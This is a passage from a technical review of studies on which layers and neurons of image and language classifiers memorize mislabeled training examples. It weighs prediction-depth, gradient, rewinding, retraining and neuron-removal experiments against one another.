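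Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, found a similarly late change with a different neighbour-based measure. They take each image's nearest neighbour in one set of activations and check how that neighbour ranks by distance in another. The average rank, rescaled, is near 0 if the neighbours stay close and near 1 if the two sets are unrelated. In very wide convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, the last hidden layer was nearly the same with and without moderate label noise. The ten class scores that follow it did lose information, and the loss grew with the share of noisy labels. They measured this on test images, so the result concerns the network's general features and not how it handles particular mislabeled examples.

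### How training changes the depth

Labels can also settle in late layers when none of them has been changed. Baldock and colleagues showed this by training VGG-16 to tell horses from deer, using 4,096 images. They replaced the usual cross-entropy loss with a zero-margin hinge loss, which penalizes a wrong class only while its score exceeds that of the given label. An image therefore stops affecting the weights once its given label leads by any amount, whereas cross-entropy keeps falling as that lead grows. They also changed the optimizer to compute each step from all the images and take very small steps.

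With both changes, the average lead of the top class fell from 16 to 0.0002, and the network grouped its training images accurately by class only in the very last layers. In the earlier layers, the probes did little better than in an untrained network. Changing only the loss function or only the optimizer did not have this effect. The researchers caution that many unknown factors may contribute, but the result shows that a high prediction depth does not prove that a network has memorized something unusual about an image.

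Data augmentation, which randomly alters the training images at each step, can also change the layer at which labels become readable. Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with every label random. They used nearest-neighbor probes to measure how well each layer still separated the true classes of test images. Without augmentation, the probes were 30% accurate after the third of the network's four stages and 15% accurate after the fourth, compared with about 36% at both points before training. With crops, flips, color changes and blends of two images, accuracy was 76% at the end of the main network, and the random labels became readable only in a small two-layer block after that. Baldock and colleagues trained without augmentation, so the prediction depths they measured may not hold for networks trained with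 it.

Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, used a related measure for whole datasets. At each layer, they average the activations for each class and assign each training image to the class with the nearest average. The "effective depth" is the first layer at which this rule disagrees with at most a chosen share of the training labels. In a ten-layer convolutional network trained on MNIST, with a tolerance of 1%, the effective depth rose from 5 to 10 when 2% of the labels were random. Part of this increase is also built into the measure, because about 1.8% of the labels are actually wrong, so a layer that sorts every image by its true class still misses the 1% threshold.

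On CIFAR-10, however, a ten-layer network with 400 channels per layer had an effective depth of 5 with the original labels and only 6 with 10% or 25% random labels, at a tolerance of 2%. With 25% random labels, about 22.5% are wrong, so a layer that meets this tolerance must match at least nine in ten of the wrong labels. Wrong labels were therefore readable several layers before the end of the network, which is the clearest sign that the regrouping can happen that early. The network was trained with crops, flips and rotations, so augmentation alone does not push wrong labels into the last layers.

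### Recent uses of prediction depth

Later work has mostly used prediction depth as a measure of difficulty. In *Towards Difficulty-Aware Analysis of Deep Neural Networks*, Meng, van den Elzen and Vilanova (2025) built it into a visual tool for inspecting individual predictions and tried the tool on CIFAR-10 test images. One image, a truck without a cabin, had a very low depth although the network classified it as a ship, which shows that the probes can agree early on the wrong class.

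*Sample Selection via Contrastive Fragmentation for Noisy Label Regression* (2025) compares training tasks by their mean prediction depth, with and without label noise, and interprets a low mean as a sign that fewer examples require memorization. It cites Stephenson and colleagues for the premise that later layers memorize. Because the interpretation assumes this premise, the depth results can't independently support it.

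Using depth from a few training runs to identify individual mislabeled images also seems risky. *Dataset Difficulty and the Role of Inductive Bias* (Kwok, Anand and colleagues, 2024) compared many other difficulty scores over 40 runs of a small residual network on CIFAR-10. Between averages from two separate sets of five runs, the median image's rank shifted by 3 to 10% of the dataset's size, and hard images generally varied most. The paper did not compute prediction depth. Baldock and colleagues found depth to be highly consistent between runs, but they measured correlations over whole datasets, which can be high even when individual images change rank considerably.

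Middle layers still reflect the true class of a mislabeled example, which makes them useful for finding label errors. *Adaptive Label Error Detection* (2026) describes a detector that uses intermediate features for this reason. Earlier layers are less affected by overfitting, but deeper ones carry richer information, so the choice of layer is a compromise. The paper attributes the difference in overfitting to gradients that shrink on their way back to the early layers, but Stephenson and colleagues' measurements in VGG-16 contradict this explanation. The detector needs only a layer in which a mislabeled cat image still resembles other cat images, so it doesn't depend on that explanation or on where the network stores the wrong labels.

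## Gradients, rewinding and retraining, layer by layer

Manifold capacity and prediction depth describe activations, so they show at which layer a wrong label can be read from the activations. Maini and colleagues used the weights to test the view that memorization happens in late layers. During training, they compared the size of the gradients that clean and mislabeled examples produce in each layer. After training, they rewound layers to earlier checkpoints and retrained single layers on clean examples only. They concluded that memorization is spread across many layers. The retraining results support that conclusion best, while the gradient results add little support.

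The experiments used two residual networks, ResNet-9 and ResNet-50, and a small vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and processes them as a sequence. The datasets were CIFAR-10, MNIST and SVHN (photographed house-number digits), each with ten classes. Usually 10% of the training examples had a random incorrect label, though in some runs it was 5% or 20%. Training lasted 50 epochs, with 512 examples per step and a learning rate (the factor that scales each step) that peaked at epoch 10.

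The researchers tested layers one at a time in ResNet-9. In ResNet-50 they grouped all layers that work at the same image size, and in the transformer they grouped all layers of a block. One "layer" in their ResNet-50 results can therefore contain many convolutions. In the standard design, the third of the four main groups has 18.

### Gradients from clean and mislabeled examples

A layer can store a wrong label only if mislabeled examples affected its weights during training. Each training step changes the weights θ_l of layer l to θ_l − η·g_l, where g_l is the gradient and η the learning rate. Maini and colleagues therefore took the gradient as a sign of how much a layer could memorize. For every layer and epoch, they computed one gradient from all the clean examples, c_l, and one from all the mislabeled examples, n_l, which add up to g_l. They divided the length of each by the square root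 of the number of weights, so that they could compare layers of different sizes, and then compared the two.

The mislabeled examples made up only 10% of the data, but their gradient was about as long as that of all the clean examples together. This was true in every layer of ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and throughout training, and the last layer did not stand out. Results were similar for the other networks and datasets. The researchers also trained ResNet-9 with between 1% and 99% of the labels wrong. At 1%, the gradient from mislabeled examples was still just slightly shorter than the one from clean examples, and at 99% it was much longer.

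Maini and colleagues then measured the cosine similarity between the gradients from the clean and mislabeled examples, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if perpendicular and −1 if opposite. In ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, the similarity stayed below −0.75 in every layer for most of the time between epochs 10 and 30, when, they report, the network learned the wrong labels. A small weight change that helped the network fit the mislabeled examples therefore tended to make it worse on the clean ones. They inferred that mislabeled examples strongly influence all layers and that learning them interferes with learning the clean examples. They add that the conflict may exist only for whole layers and not for each neuron.

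### Why the two gradients balance

We should expect equal and opposite gradients whenever the total gradient is small. If the total gradient reaches zero during training, it is zero in each layer, so c_l + n_l = 0. The two parts then have the same length and a cosine similarity of exactly −1 in every layer, whatever that layer stores.

The same holds approximately when the total is small but not zero. If its length is a fraction ε of the length of c_l, with ε below 1, then

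- 1 − ε ≤ ‖n_l‖ / ‖c_l‖ ≤ 1 + ε
- cos(c_l, n_l) ≤ −√(1 − ε²)

where ‖·‖ means length. With ε = 0.3, the two lengths differ by at most 30% and the cosine is −0.95 or lower. Even a total gradient 66% as long as the clean one forces the cosine down to −0.75. Maini and colleagues report that the total gradient was much shorter than either part, which is all this argument needs.

A network can show the whole pattern without having memorized anything. Suppose it treats all cats identically, giving each the same probability p of being a cat. Of 1,000 cats in the training set, 900 are labeled "cat" and 100 are labeled something else. With cross-entropy loss, each cat labeled "cat" pushes the score for "cat" up with strength 1 − p, and each mislabeled cat pushes it down with strength p. The pushes balance when 900 × (1 − p) = 100 × p, which gives p = 0.9. Each group then pushes with a total strength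 of 90, and a single mislabeled cat pushes nine times as hard as a correctly labeled one. The pushes cancel in every layer because the network treats all cats identically.

With 1% of the labels wrong, the gradients from the correctly labeled and mislabeled examples balance at p = 0.99, where each has a strength of 9.9. This fits the nearly equal gradient lengths at that noise rate. The result at 99% noise does not fit, because two gradients of very different lengths can't nearly cancel. The total gradient in those runs must have been substantial for much of training.

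The balance therefore can't show where memorization happens. A network that stored every wrong label in its last layer would have the same balance in its first layer, as long as the total gradient was small. The weights move only by what remains after the two parts of the gradient cancel, and the lengths of those parts don't show what the remainder does. Stephenson and colleagues saw clean and mislabeled examples contribute similar gradients late in training in VGG-16, the main network behind the view that memorization happens in late layers. The similarity is less striking because they had reassigned half of the labels, but it shows that the pattern is also compatible with their conclusion. Dankers and Titov later forced language models to memorize in chosen layers and found that gradients did not reliably identify those layers.

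### Rewinding single layers

Maini and colleagues rewound one layer or group of layers at a time and measured accuracy on clean and mislabeled training examples separately. Unlike Stephenson and colleagues, they could therefore see directly whether the network still predicted the wrong labels.

Rewinding the final layers had little effect on wrong-label accuracy. During training, this accuracy had stayed below 20% until epoch 30, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' other statement that the network learned the wrong labels between epochs 10 and 30. Under either account, checkpoints from early in that period predate most of the memorization. The trained network still output most of the wrong labels without whatever its final layers had learned after those checkpoints.

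Which layers mattered depended on the network and the data. On CIFAR-10, the critical layers for mislabeled examples were at different depths in the three networks. In ResNet-50, the third group of layers was the most important on CIFAR-10, and the fourth group was on MNIST. The fourth group is the last before the classifier, so the MNIST result is an exception to the general finding that late layers are not critical.

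Singhal and Kim (2025), in *Impact of Layer Norm on Memorization and Generalization in Transformers*, also found that a layer's role depends on the architecture. They studied layer normalization, which brings activations to a standard average and spread and then rescales them with learned parameters. They trained transformers on data with 1% wrong labels and left out these parameters in the early, middle or late layers.

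Singhal and Kim trained transformers with the normalization parameters left out of some layers. In language models such as BERT, which normalize after adding a block's output to its input, this reduced memorization most when done in the early layers, and the models predicted the true labels of many mislabeled examples. In models that normalize before each block's computation, such as GPT-2 and vision transformers, memorization persisted and accuracy on new examples fell, with changes to the early layers again having the largest effect. Because the models were changed before training, the experiment shows which layers help a transformer memorize, but not where a normally trained one keeps the wrong labels.

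Maini and colleagues point out two weaknesses of rewinding. The layers that mattered for mislabeled examples were largely the ones that mattered for clean examples, so those layers may just be fragile. Layers also learn at different speeds. If a layer's weights have almost stopped changing by epoch 20, rewinding them to that point has almost no effect, even if the layer already holds traces of wrong labels. To avoid both problems, the researchers reset layers completely and retrained them.

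### Retraining a layer on clean examples

In the retraining experiment, they reset one layer of ResNet-9 to its initial random weights, froze the other layers, and trained the reset layer for up to 20 epochs on only the clean examples. During retraining, they measured how often the network gave the mislabeled examples their wrong labels.

For most layers, including the last few, wrong-label accuracy returned to nearly 100%. The starting weights were set before training, so the information about the wrong labels must have come from the frozen layers. None of the layers where accuracy recovered can therefore have been the only one storing the wrong labels, which rules out the simplest version of the late-layer view, that the last layer alone stores them.

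If the wrong labels do not return, the result is inconclusive, as a small example shows. Suppose the reset layer receives two numbers, s and m, from the layers below. The number s is +1 for pictures of dogs and −1 for pictures of cats. The number m is 0 for every clean image and 3 for one cat labeled "dog". The layer computes a·s + b·m, and the network answers "dog" if the result is positive.

Training on clean examples moves a to a positive value, say 1, but doesn't change b, because m is 0 for all of them. For the mislabeled cat the result is −1 + 3b, so the network outputs "dog" only if b is greater than 1/3. The original training had raised b above 1/3, but the reset returns it to its random starting value, where it stays. The network therefore loses the wrong label unless that starting value happens to be above 1/3. The layers below still distinguish this cat from the clean examples,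 but the retrained layer doesn't learn to use that difference.

The lower layers could also have memorized the label by changing s to +1 for this cat, so that the layers above receive input like a dog's. Any layer that handles clean dogs correctly will then output "dog" for this cat, so the wrong label returns after retraining.

When layer 5 of a ResNet-9 was retrained on clean MNIST examples with the other layers frozen, accuracy on the wrong labels rose above 70%, then ended below 10%. The peak is far above the roughly 10% expected from guessing among ten classes, so the frozen layers must have held the information for most of the wrong labels. Further training moved layer 5 to weights that no longer passed this information on. Maini and colleagues therefore accept high wrong-label accuracy at any point during retraining as proof that a layer is redundant. They saw similar rises and falls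 in other runs and describe the final values as close to random. But a network with 99% accuracy on ten classes would give a particular wrong label by ordinary error only about 0.1% of the time, so a final value of several percent would still mean that some wrong labels survived.

The main exceptions were layers 4 and 5 of ResNet-9. On their project page, Maini and colleagues call these layers more important for memorization because all the others could be retrained to 100% accuracy on the wrong labels. By their paper's reasoning, this is only a plausible guess, since a failed recovery is inconclusive. Even if the guess is right, it does not support the view that memorization happens mainly in the late layers, because the last few layers also recovered.

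### Unusual images with correct labels

Networks may also have to memorize correctly labeled images that look unlike the rest of their class. To find such images, Maini and colleagues used an existing consistency score, which estimates how often networks trained without an image still predict its label. They counted images with a score below 0.5 as atypical and repeated their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 without adding any wrong labels.

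The atypical images again contributed about as much gradient as the far more numerous typical ones, and rewinding again pointed to several layers. In the retraining experiment, the network could reach 100% accuracy on the atypical images whichever layer the researchers reset and retrained on typical ones. They conclude that memorization of atypical examples is even more dispersed than memorization of wrong labels.

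The two kinds of examples have different baselines, which weakens that comparison. A picture of an oddly posed cat still contains evidence that it is a cat, and about 40% of networks that never trained on an image with a score of 0.4 still give it the correct label. Ordinary recognition can therefore get a retrained layer part of the way to 100% on these images, but it barely helps predict a random wrong label. Reaching 100% requires more than recognition, so the frozen layers probably held some memorized information about these images too.

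### The two rewinding experiments side by side

Stephenson and colleagues rewound one late layer of VGG-16 and recovered most of the test accuracy that memorization had cost. Maini and colleagues rewound late layers and found the wrong labels mostly still in place. These results seem to contradict each other, but the experiments differed in many ways:

| | Stephenson and colleagues | Maini and colleagues |
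|---|---|---|
| Networks | VGG-16, AlexNet, ResNet-18 | ResNet-9, ResNet-50, small vision transformer |
| Data | CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | CIFAR-10, MNIST, SVHN (10 classes each) |
| Changed labels | 50%, a few of them correct by chance | 5, 10 or 20%, all incorrect |
| Training | Up to 1,000 epochs, small constant learning rate | 50 epochs, learning rate that rises and falls |
| Accuracy measured after rewinding | Whole training set; test images | Clean training examples; mislabeled training examples |
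| Effect of rewinding late layers | Test accuracy largely recovers | Wrong-label accuracy changes little |

The difference in what they measured could by itself explain the disagreement. Suppose that after memorization, the wrong class outscores the correct one by 5 points for a mislabeled training image and by 1 point for a new image that the network has begun to misclassify. If rewinding a late layer reduces both leads by 3 points, the network classifies the new image correctly again but still predicts the wrong label for the mislabeled one. The lead is plausibly larger for mislabeled images because training directly raised the scores of their wrong labels.

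In that case both findings would be correct. Wrong-label accuracy in the rewound VGG-16 or test accuracy in the rewound ResNet-9 would settle this, but neither team reported it.

The number of wrong labels may matter too. Both CIFAR datasets have 50,000 training images, so Stephenson and colleagues' VGG-16 network had to fit about 25,000 random labels, while Maini and colleagues' networks usually had to fit 5,000. Each label took about 6.6 bits to specify in the first case, with 100 possible classes, and about 3.2 bits in the second, with nine possible incorrect classes. The VGG-16 network therefore had to store roughly ten times as much information about its random labels as Maini and colleagues' networks usually did.

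Zhang and colleagues found that the upper layers of fully connected networks tolerated resets better as the networks became wider, and that the trend was weaker on CIFAR-10 than on the easier MNIST. If single layers are dispensable because the network has spare capacity, a network that has to memorize many more labels might depend more on each layer. Maini and colleagues' rewinding experiments do not test this, since they stop at 20% noise.

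Architecture is a third possible explanation. All of Maini and colleagues' networks have shortcut connections, which let activations bypass a rewound block, while VGG-16 and AlexNet have none. Zhang and colleagues had already found that the critical layers were at the bottom of VGG networks but scattered through residual ones. Shortcuts can't be the whole explanation, though, because Stephenson and colleagues saw test accuracy recover in ResNet-18 as well.

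The much longer training might also have changed the late layers in ways that 50 epochs do not, but neither team compared training lengths in its rewinding experiments. The difference in measured outcomes seems the best explanation to check first, since it does not require the networks to differ. The broader dispute was still open when *Probing Layer-Wise Memorization and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks via Model Stitching* (Gupta, Saha and Rai, 2026) described the findings on where memorization happens as contradictory.

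### What single-layer tests leave open

Maini and colleagues changed only one layer of ResNet-9 at a time, so they could have missed a lot if the network stored the wrong labels redundantly. If any two of the last three layers were enough to produce all the wrong labels, resetting and retraining any one of the three would bring wrong-label accuracy back to 100%. The late-layer view would then be correct for this network, even though every single-layer test would seem to contradict it. The results would also look the same if all nine layers contributed a little and none was decisive.

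Trained networks also tolerate other changes to single layers. *Layer-wise Linear Mode Connectivity* (2023) reports that averaging the weights of two trained networks one layer at a time did insignificant harm compared with averaging the whole networks. If a trained network can tolerate most changes to one layer, then its tolerance of rewinding a late layer is weak evidence about what that layer stores.

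The ResNet-50 results are more informative here because the researchers rewound whole groups of layers. On CIFAR-10, rewinding all nine convolutions in the last group had less effect than rewinding the group before it. This is evidence against the late layers of this network jointly holding the wrong labels, although on MNIST rewinding the last group had the largest effect.

A direct test would reset the last two or three layers of ResNet-9 together and retrain them on clean examples. If the wrong labels returned, the earlier layers would have to contain enough information to produce them, and redundancy among the late layers could no longer explain the result. Testing all 36 pairs of the nine layers would also be feasible, since 20 epochs per pair adds up to 720 epochs, about as many as training the network 14 times. Dankers and Titov ran similar tests on language models, retraining blocks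 of neighbouring layers that ranged from a single layer to all twelve.

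## Removing neurons until a memorized label flips

A layer of an image network can contain hundreds of channels, and a wrong label might depend on a few of them in each of several layers. Resetting whole layers would not reveal this, so Maini and colleagues also removed neurons from a trained network one at a time, starting with the most important, until its prediction for a chosen training image changed. This took about a third as many removals for mislabeled images as for clean ones. They concluded that memorization is confined to a few neurons scattered over several layers. But the count would also be low if the network's wrong answers were easier to change, regardless of where it stored them.

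### The greedy search

For a training image x_i with label y_i, the search repeats four steps:

1. Add random noise to the image five times, run the network on each noisy copy, and average the outputs.
2. Score every neuron by how strongly its weights could raise the loss on this image while keeping the average loss on a random batch of training images low.
3. Set the output of the highest-scoring neuron to zero.
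4. Stop if the averaged output now favors a class other than y_i. Otherwise, return to step 1 with the neuron still switched off.

In symbols, the neuron to remove is

(l*, j*) = argmax over l, j of [ ∇_{θ_l} ( ℓ(F̄(x_i), y_i) − (1/n) Σ_k ℓ(F̄(x_k), y_k) ) ]_j

F̄ is the network with its output averaged over the noisy copies, θ_l denotes the weights of layer l, and j runs over the neurons in that layer. The loss ℓ is high when the network gives a label a low probability. The formula selects the neuron with the largest gradient of the difference between the loss on the chosen image and the average loss on n training images. Since y_i is the label used in training, the search is meant to stop the network from answering "dog" for a cat labeled "dog".

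Without the subtracted average, the search might choose a neuron that every class depends on and flip the prediction by breaking the network. The noise is there because tiny, specially chosen disturbances can flip a network's prediction for almost any image, and a gradient-based search is good at finding them. A flip that holds for the average of five noisy copies is less likely to come from such a disturbance.

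The printed formula doesn't specify how to combine a channel's many weights into one score. Torkzadehmahani, Nasirigerdeh and colleagues (2024) reused the search in *Improved Localized Machine Unlearning Through the Lens of Memorization*, and they describe multiplying each weight by its gradient and adding up the magnitudes over the channel. The multiplication makes sense because setting a weight w with gradient g to zero changes the loss by roughly −w·g. A weight of 0.01 with a gradient of 5 therefore matters less than a weight of 1 with a gradient of 0.5. However, taking magnitudes discards the sign, so removing a high-scoring channel may strengthen the label.

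The greedy search gives only an upper limit on the minimum number of neurons needed to flip a prediction, though Maini and colleagues describe the result as the minimum itself. For example, two redundant channels may each score low even if removing both would be enough to flip the prediction.

### Five removals against sixteen

Maini and colleagues ran the search on 1,000 clean and 1,000 mislabeled images in ResNet-9, trained on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels. They averaged the number of neurons removed for each image over 30 training runs. Flipping the prediction took an average of 5.1 removed neurons for mislabeled images and 15.7 for clean ones. More than 90% of the mislabeled images needed fewer than 10.

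Accuracy on the rest of the training set was about 10 points higher after a mislabeled image had flipped than after a clean one had. But the network had also lost only a third as many neurons. If every removal lowered accuracy by the same amount, the 10.6 extra removals for a clean image would account for 0.94 points each, and the network would lose about 5 points in total for a mislabeled image and 15 for a clean one. So the neurons removed for mislabeled images are not necessarily less important to other images than those removed for clean ones.

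The critical neurons for both groups were scattered over several layers, and these were mostly the same layers for each group. This agrees with the paper's layer experiments, in which no single late layer held the wrong labels. We would also expect this result if the search mostly found neurons that are influential for any image.

Maini and colleagues suggest using the neuron count to find label errors, by flagging images that flip after few removals. They report an AUC of 0.89, meaning that a randomly chosen mislabeled image flipped after fewer removals than a randomly chosen clean one 89% of the time, with ties counting half. Two other methods use training history. One measures how early a network learns an example and scored 0.87, and the other measures how soon the network forgets an example after training continues without it and scored 0.93. The neuron count needs no such history, so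 it could in principle work on any finished model. However, the published counts were averages over 30 training runs, and a count from a single network may be less reliable.

*Identifying Mislabeled Data using the Area Under the Margin Ranking* (2020) finds label errors without examining any neurons. At each epoch, it subtracts the highest score among the other labels from the score of the assigned label, then averages this difference over training. For a bird labeled "dog", the difference is negative during most of training, while the network still scores "bird" higher.

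### How far ahead the label was

As with damage to whole layers, mislabeled images may flip sooner simply because their assigned labels have a smaller lead, or output margin, over the runner-up class. If each removal took 0.4 off every image's lead, five removals would use up a lead of 2.0 and sixteen would use up a lead of 6.4. These counts are close to the averages Maini and colleagues found, even though no neuron in this example stores a label.

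The number of neurons that must be removed to flip a label is roughly the label's lead divided by the amount each removal reduces it. If a few neurons store a wrong label, removing one of them should reduce the lead by an unusually large amount. If wrong labels merely have small leads, each removal can reduce the lead by the same amount as for a clean image. Leads alone would explain the result only if they were about three times as large for clean images as for mislabeled ones. Maini and colleagues did not report the leads.

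Other measurements make a smaller lead plausible. In *The Missing Margin*, Theunissen, Mouton and Davel (2023) measured the input margin, the smallest change to an image that brings the network to a tie between two classes. They trained networks with one hidden layer on MNIST with 20% wrong labels, and small convolutional networks on CIFAR-10 with 10% wrong labels, the same rate Maini and colleagues used. In both cases, mislabeled images had much smaller input margins than clean images in the same network.

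Theunissen and colleagues attribute this to crowding. An image of a cat labeled "dog" lies close to many cat images labeled "cat", so if a network fits all of these labels, its decision boundary has to pass through the narrow gap between them. On MNIST, the images with the smallest margins were those closest to an image with a different label. The pattern was less clear on CIFAR-10, where relabeling an image rarely put it much closer to one with a different label.

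Baldock and colleagues approximate the input margin as the lead divided by how fast the lead changes as the image changes, so mislabeled images could have small input margins because their leads are small, because their leads change quickly, or both. They also found that images with a greater prediction depth had smaller leads and input margins on average. Memorized wrong labels tend to settle in late layers, so they probably have smaller leads too, but this is an inference from one correlation to another.

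The noise that the search adds to images could widen the difference. *Can Neural Nets Learn the Same Model Twice?* (Somepalli, Fowl and colleagues, 2022) measured how far an image can move in random directions before the prediction changes, and this distance was also much smaller for mislabeled images than for correctly labeled ones. Noise moves an image in a random direction, so it is more likely to carry a mislabeled image across the boundary. The averaged output would then favor the wrong label less strongly, even before the search removed any neurons.

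### Removing neurons at random

Five years before the greedy search, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) removed neurons in random order in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*. They trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, after shuffling different shares of the labels. They then set more and more neurons to zero and measured training accuracy. Accuracy fell faster in networks trained on shuffled labels, although shuffling a larger share did not always make it fall faster. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, adding random noise to all neurons also harmed these networks more.

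Morcos and colleagues expected this because memorizing separate labels takes more of a network's capacity than learning a general pattern. A network that memorizes should therefore use more of its neurons, so removing neurons at random is more likely to remove ones it depends on.

Memorized labels probably depend on many more neurons than the few that a greedy search removes before the prediction flips. If a wrong label depended on only five neurons and survived until all five were gone, removing a random half of the network's neurons would erase it only about 3% of the time, or (1/2)^5. In these experiments, memorized labels withstood random removal poorly. The few neurons that the search removes may still matter more than the others, but random removal can't show whether they do.

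The number of removals also depends on how the network was trained. Morcos and colleagues point out that a network trained with dropout can store a memorized label in several neurons, but training doesn't favor more copies than dropout requires. They tested this on MNIST with completely shuffled labels and dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30%. Training accuracy hardly changed until the share of removed neurons passed the dropout rate, and then it fell quickly. Convolutional networks trained with batch normalization, which standardizes each channel's activations, tolerated more removals than networks trained without it. The average of 5.1 therefore applies only to one kind of network and training method.

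### Storage or a small lead

The class the network predicts after the flip could help test whether the removed neurons stored the memorized label or the label merely had a small lead over the others. Frequent flips to unrelated classes would count against storage, but a return to the true class would fit both explanations. If the removals erased only the memorized label, a cat labeled "dog" should become "cat" again. The result would probably be much the same if "dog" had only a small lead, since the true class is likely to be the runner-up. Gu and colleagues found that in wide networks, most neighbours of a mislabeled image still come from its original class, so general damage would also tend to turn "dog" into "cat". Maini and colleagues counted any change away from the training label as a flip and did not report the new class.

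Knowing whether the same neurons recur would be more informative. An experimenter could repeat the search for one image in one network with new noise and batches. If five neurons store the label, each search should find the same five. Comparing separately trained networks is harder because a channel in one has no fixed counterpart in another.

The critical neurons should also differ from image to image, but the number of channels limits how much they can. The network had to fit about 5,000 wrong labels. At 5.1 critical neurons each, that makes 25,500 in total, counting repeats, while common versions of ResNet-9 have roughly 1,300 to 2,300 channels. An average channel would therefore be critical for 11 to 20 mislabeled images, in addition to its role for clean ones. Maini and colleagues compare their search to the search for a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical brain cell that responds to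 one familiar person. Their network has too few channels for each wrong label to have its own, though each label could still depend on its own combination of shared channels.

Research on other kinds of networks also found shared neurons. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* (2023) tested five methods for finding the neurons behind a language model's memory of a text passage. Even the successful methods found neurons that were not specific to one passage. *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2024) compared image networks trained with and without labels. In networks trained without labels, many neurons responded strongly to individual training images, and these neurons occurred in every layer. In networks trained with labels, neurons tended to respond to whole classes instead.

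Matching images by their leads would address the objection most directly. If clean and mislabeled images start with equal leads under the same noise, and the mislabeled ones still flip sooner, then each removal must reduce their leads by more. Removing random neurons from the same layers would be a useful control. If mislabeled images still flip after about a third as many removals as clean ones, the greedy search has not found anything special about where their labels are stored.

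No published study appears to have made either comparison on mislabeled images. The closest evidence comes from *Reason to Rote* (2025), which studied small transformers trained on arithmetic. It reports that restoring some neurons' activations to what they were before memorization sharply reduced memorized wrong answers and barely affected other answers.

The search also needs to be tested on a network where the location of the memorized labels is known. *Do Localization Methods Actually Localize Memorized Data in LLMs?* did this for language models by writing new information into a small set of weights and testing whether each method could find those weights. Maini and colleagues had suitable image networks, since they trained some to keep wrong labels in dedicated neurons, but they did not report running the search on them.

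### Reusing the search on correctly labeled images

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues included a control for random choice, but their images had ordinary labels. They wanted a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 to forget 10% of its training images, all from two classes. They ran the search on each of these images, pooled the channels it found, and reset them. They then retrained those channels and the final classifier on the remaining data. The goal was to match the accuracy that a new network trained without the forgotten images achieved on them.

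The edited network remained 13 points more accurate on the forgotten images than the target. When the same number of channels in each layer was chosen at random, the gap was 19 points. The search therefore found channels that mattered more than others in the same layers, but resetting them left much of the memorized information in place. Another method, which scored channels for whole batches of images at once, came within 3 points of the target while changing about the same share of the weights. The channels that flip a prediction soonest are evidently not always the best ones to reset when trying to make a network forget.

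Wang and colleagues could not repeat the search because a network trained without labels has no predicted label to flip. Neither study replicates the search on mislabeled data.

### Neurons for minority groups

*Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (You, Dai and colleagues, 2025) looked for similar neurons that memorize correctly labeled but unusual images. It used Waterbirds, a dataset in which most land birds appear on land and most water birds on water. The minority groups are land birds on water and water birds on land. A network that relies on the background gets these wrong unless it learns them as exceptions.

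You et al. set one to three channels of a ResNet-50 to zero and measured the change in training accuracy for each group. When they chose the channels with the largest gradients for a group, accuracy changed by up to 12 points in the minority groups and by at most 2.2 points in the majority groups. Removing the top channels within a single layer also affected the minority groups more, and the influential layers were mostly early. They conclude that a small set of neurons memorizes the minority examples.

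The margin objection also applies here. Before any removal, the network correctly classified only 48% of the land birds on water and 70% of the water birds on land, compared with about 97% in each majority group. With only two classes and accuracies this close to 50%, many minority images probably lie near the boundary, where a small disturbance can change the answer. The researchers also tried removing the channels with the largest weights, which are the same channels for every group, and the minority groups still changed more.

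Test images provide better evidence for memorization. Removing the critical channels consistently lowered the minority groups' training accuracy, while their test accuracy stayed relatively stable. If the removals had only disturbed images near the decision boundary, they should have affected minority test images too. Test accuracy could still look stable if about as many predictions became right as became wrong, so it would help to know how many individual predictions changed.

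## Twelve language tasks, and a test of the localization methods

To test four methods for finding the layers that memorize wrong labels, Dankers and Titov trained language models in which only two chosen layers could learn those labels, then checked which methods found the two layers. The neuron search still lacks a test of this kind. Dankers and Titov also applied the methods to models trained in the ordinary way on twelve tasks. In those models, many layers contributed to memorization, and the early ones generally mattered most. This is close to the opposite of what Stephenson and colleagues concluded from image networks.

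### Models, tasks and methods

The four main models, BERT, OPT, Pythia and GPT-Neo, are 12-layer transformers that had already been trained on large collections of text. Dankers and Titov added a new output layer for each task's classes, then fine-tuned the models by training them further on a small dataset for that task. They froze the numbers that represent each word at the input, so the models had to memorize wrong labels in the layers above.

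Five of the tasks test general language understanding. In RTE, for example, the model decides whether one text follows from another, and in WiC whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Three tasks concern sentiment or emotion, including SST-2, which sorts film reviews into positive and negative. Two concern hate speech, and two the topic of a text or question. The datasets have 2 to 8 classes and 2,500 to 16,000 training examples. For every model trained on data with 15% wrong labels, the researchers trained a counterpart on the original labels with the same random seed.

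In layer retraining, they reset a block of neighbouring layers to its weights from before fine-tuning and retrained it for five epochs. In layer swapping, they replaced the block with the counterpart's. After each, they measured the memorization error, the share of mislabeled examples that no longer get their wrong label. They divided it by the error after changing all twelve layers, so 0 means the model kept every wrong label and 1 means it lost as many as it did when all twelve were changed.

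They use gradients to estimate how strongly each layer would have to change for the model to forget the wrong labels, and assume that the layers with the largest gradients store those labels. They also use probes to detect from a layer's activations whether an example is mislabeled, without predicting its class. If a probe does better at layer 5 than at layer 4, they count the improvement as evidence that layer 5 is involved.

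### Wrong labels in two known layers

To test the localization methods against a known answer, Dankers and Titov trained each model on two tasks together. Training on RTE, which kept its correct labels, updated every layer, but training on the other task, which had wrong labels, updated only two layers (1 and 2, 6 and 7, or 11 and 12). They used two tasks to tune the gradient method and tested all four methods on the remaining nine. A method succeeded if it gave its highest score to one of the two layers trained on the wrong labels. Random guessing would succeed 17% of the time (2 layers out of 12).

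Swapping and retraining succeeded almost every time, while gradients and probes succeeded just over 60% of the time. For Pythia, gradients did barely better than guessing. On the two tuning tasks, no adjustment raised the accuracy of gradients for Pythia above 8%, although the one the researchers adopted reached 58 to 75% for the other models. Gradients did poorly partly because their sizes differ between layers for reasons unrelated to memorization. Even in a BERT model whose layers had not been trained on the task, gradients tended to be largest in the final layers.

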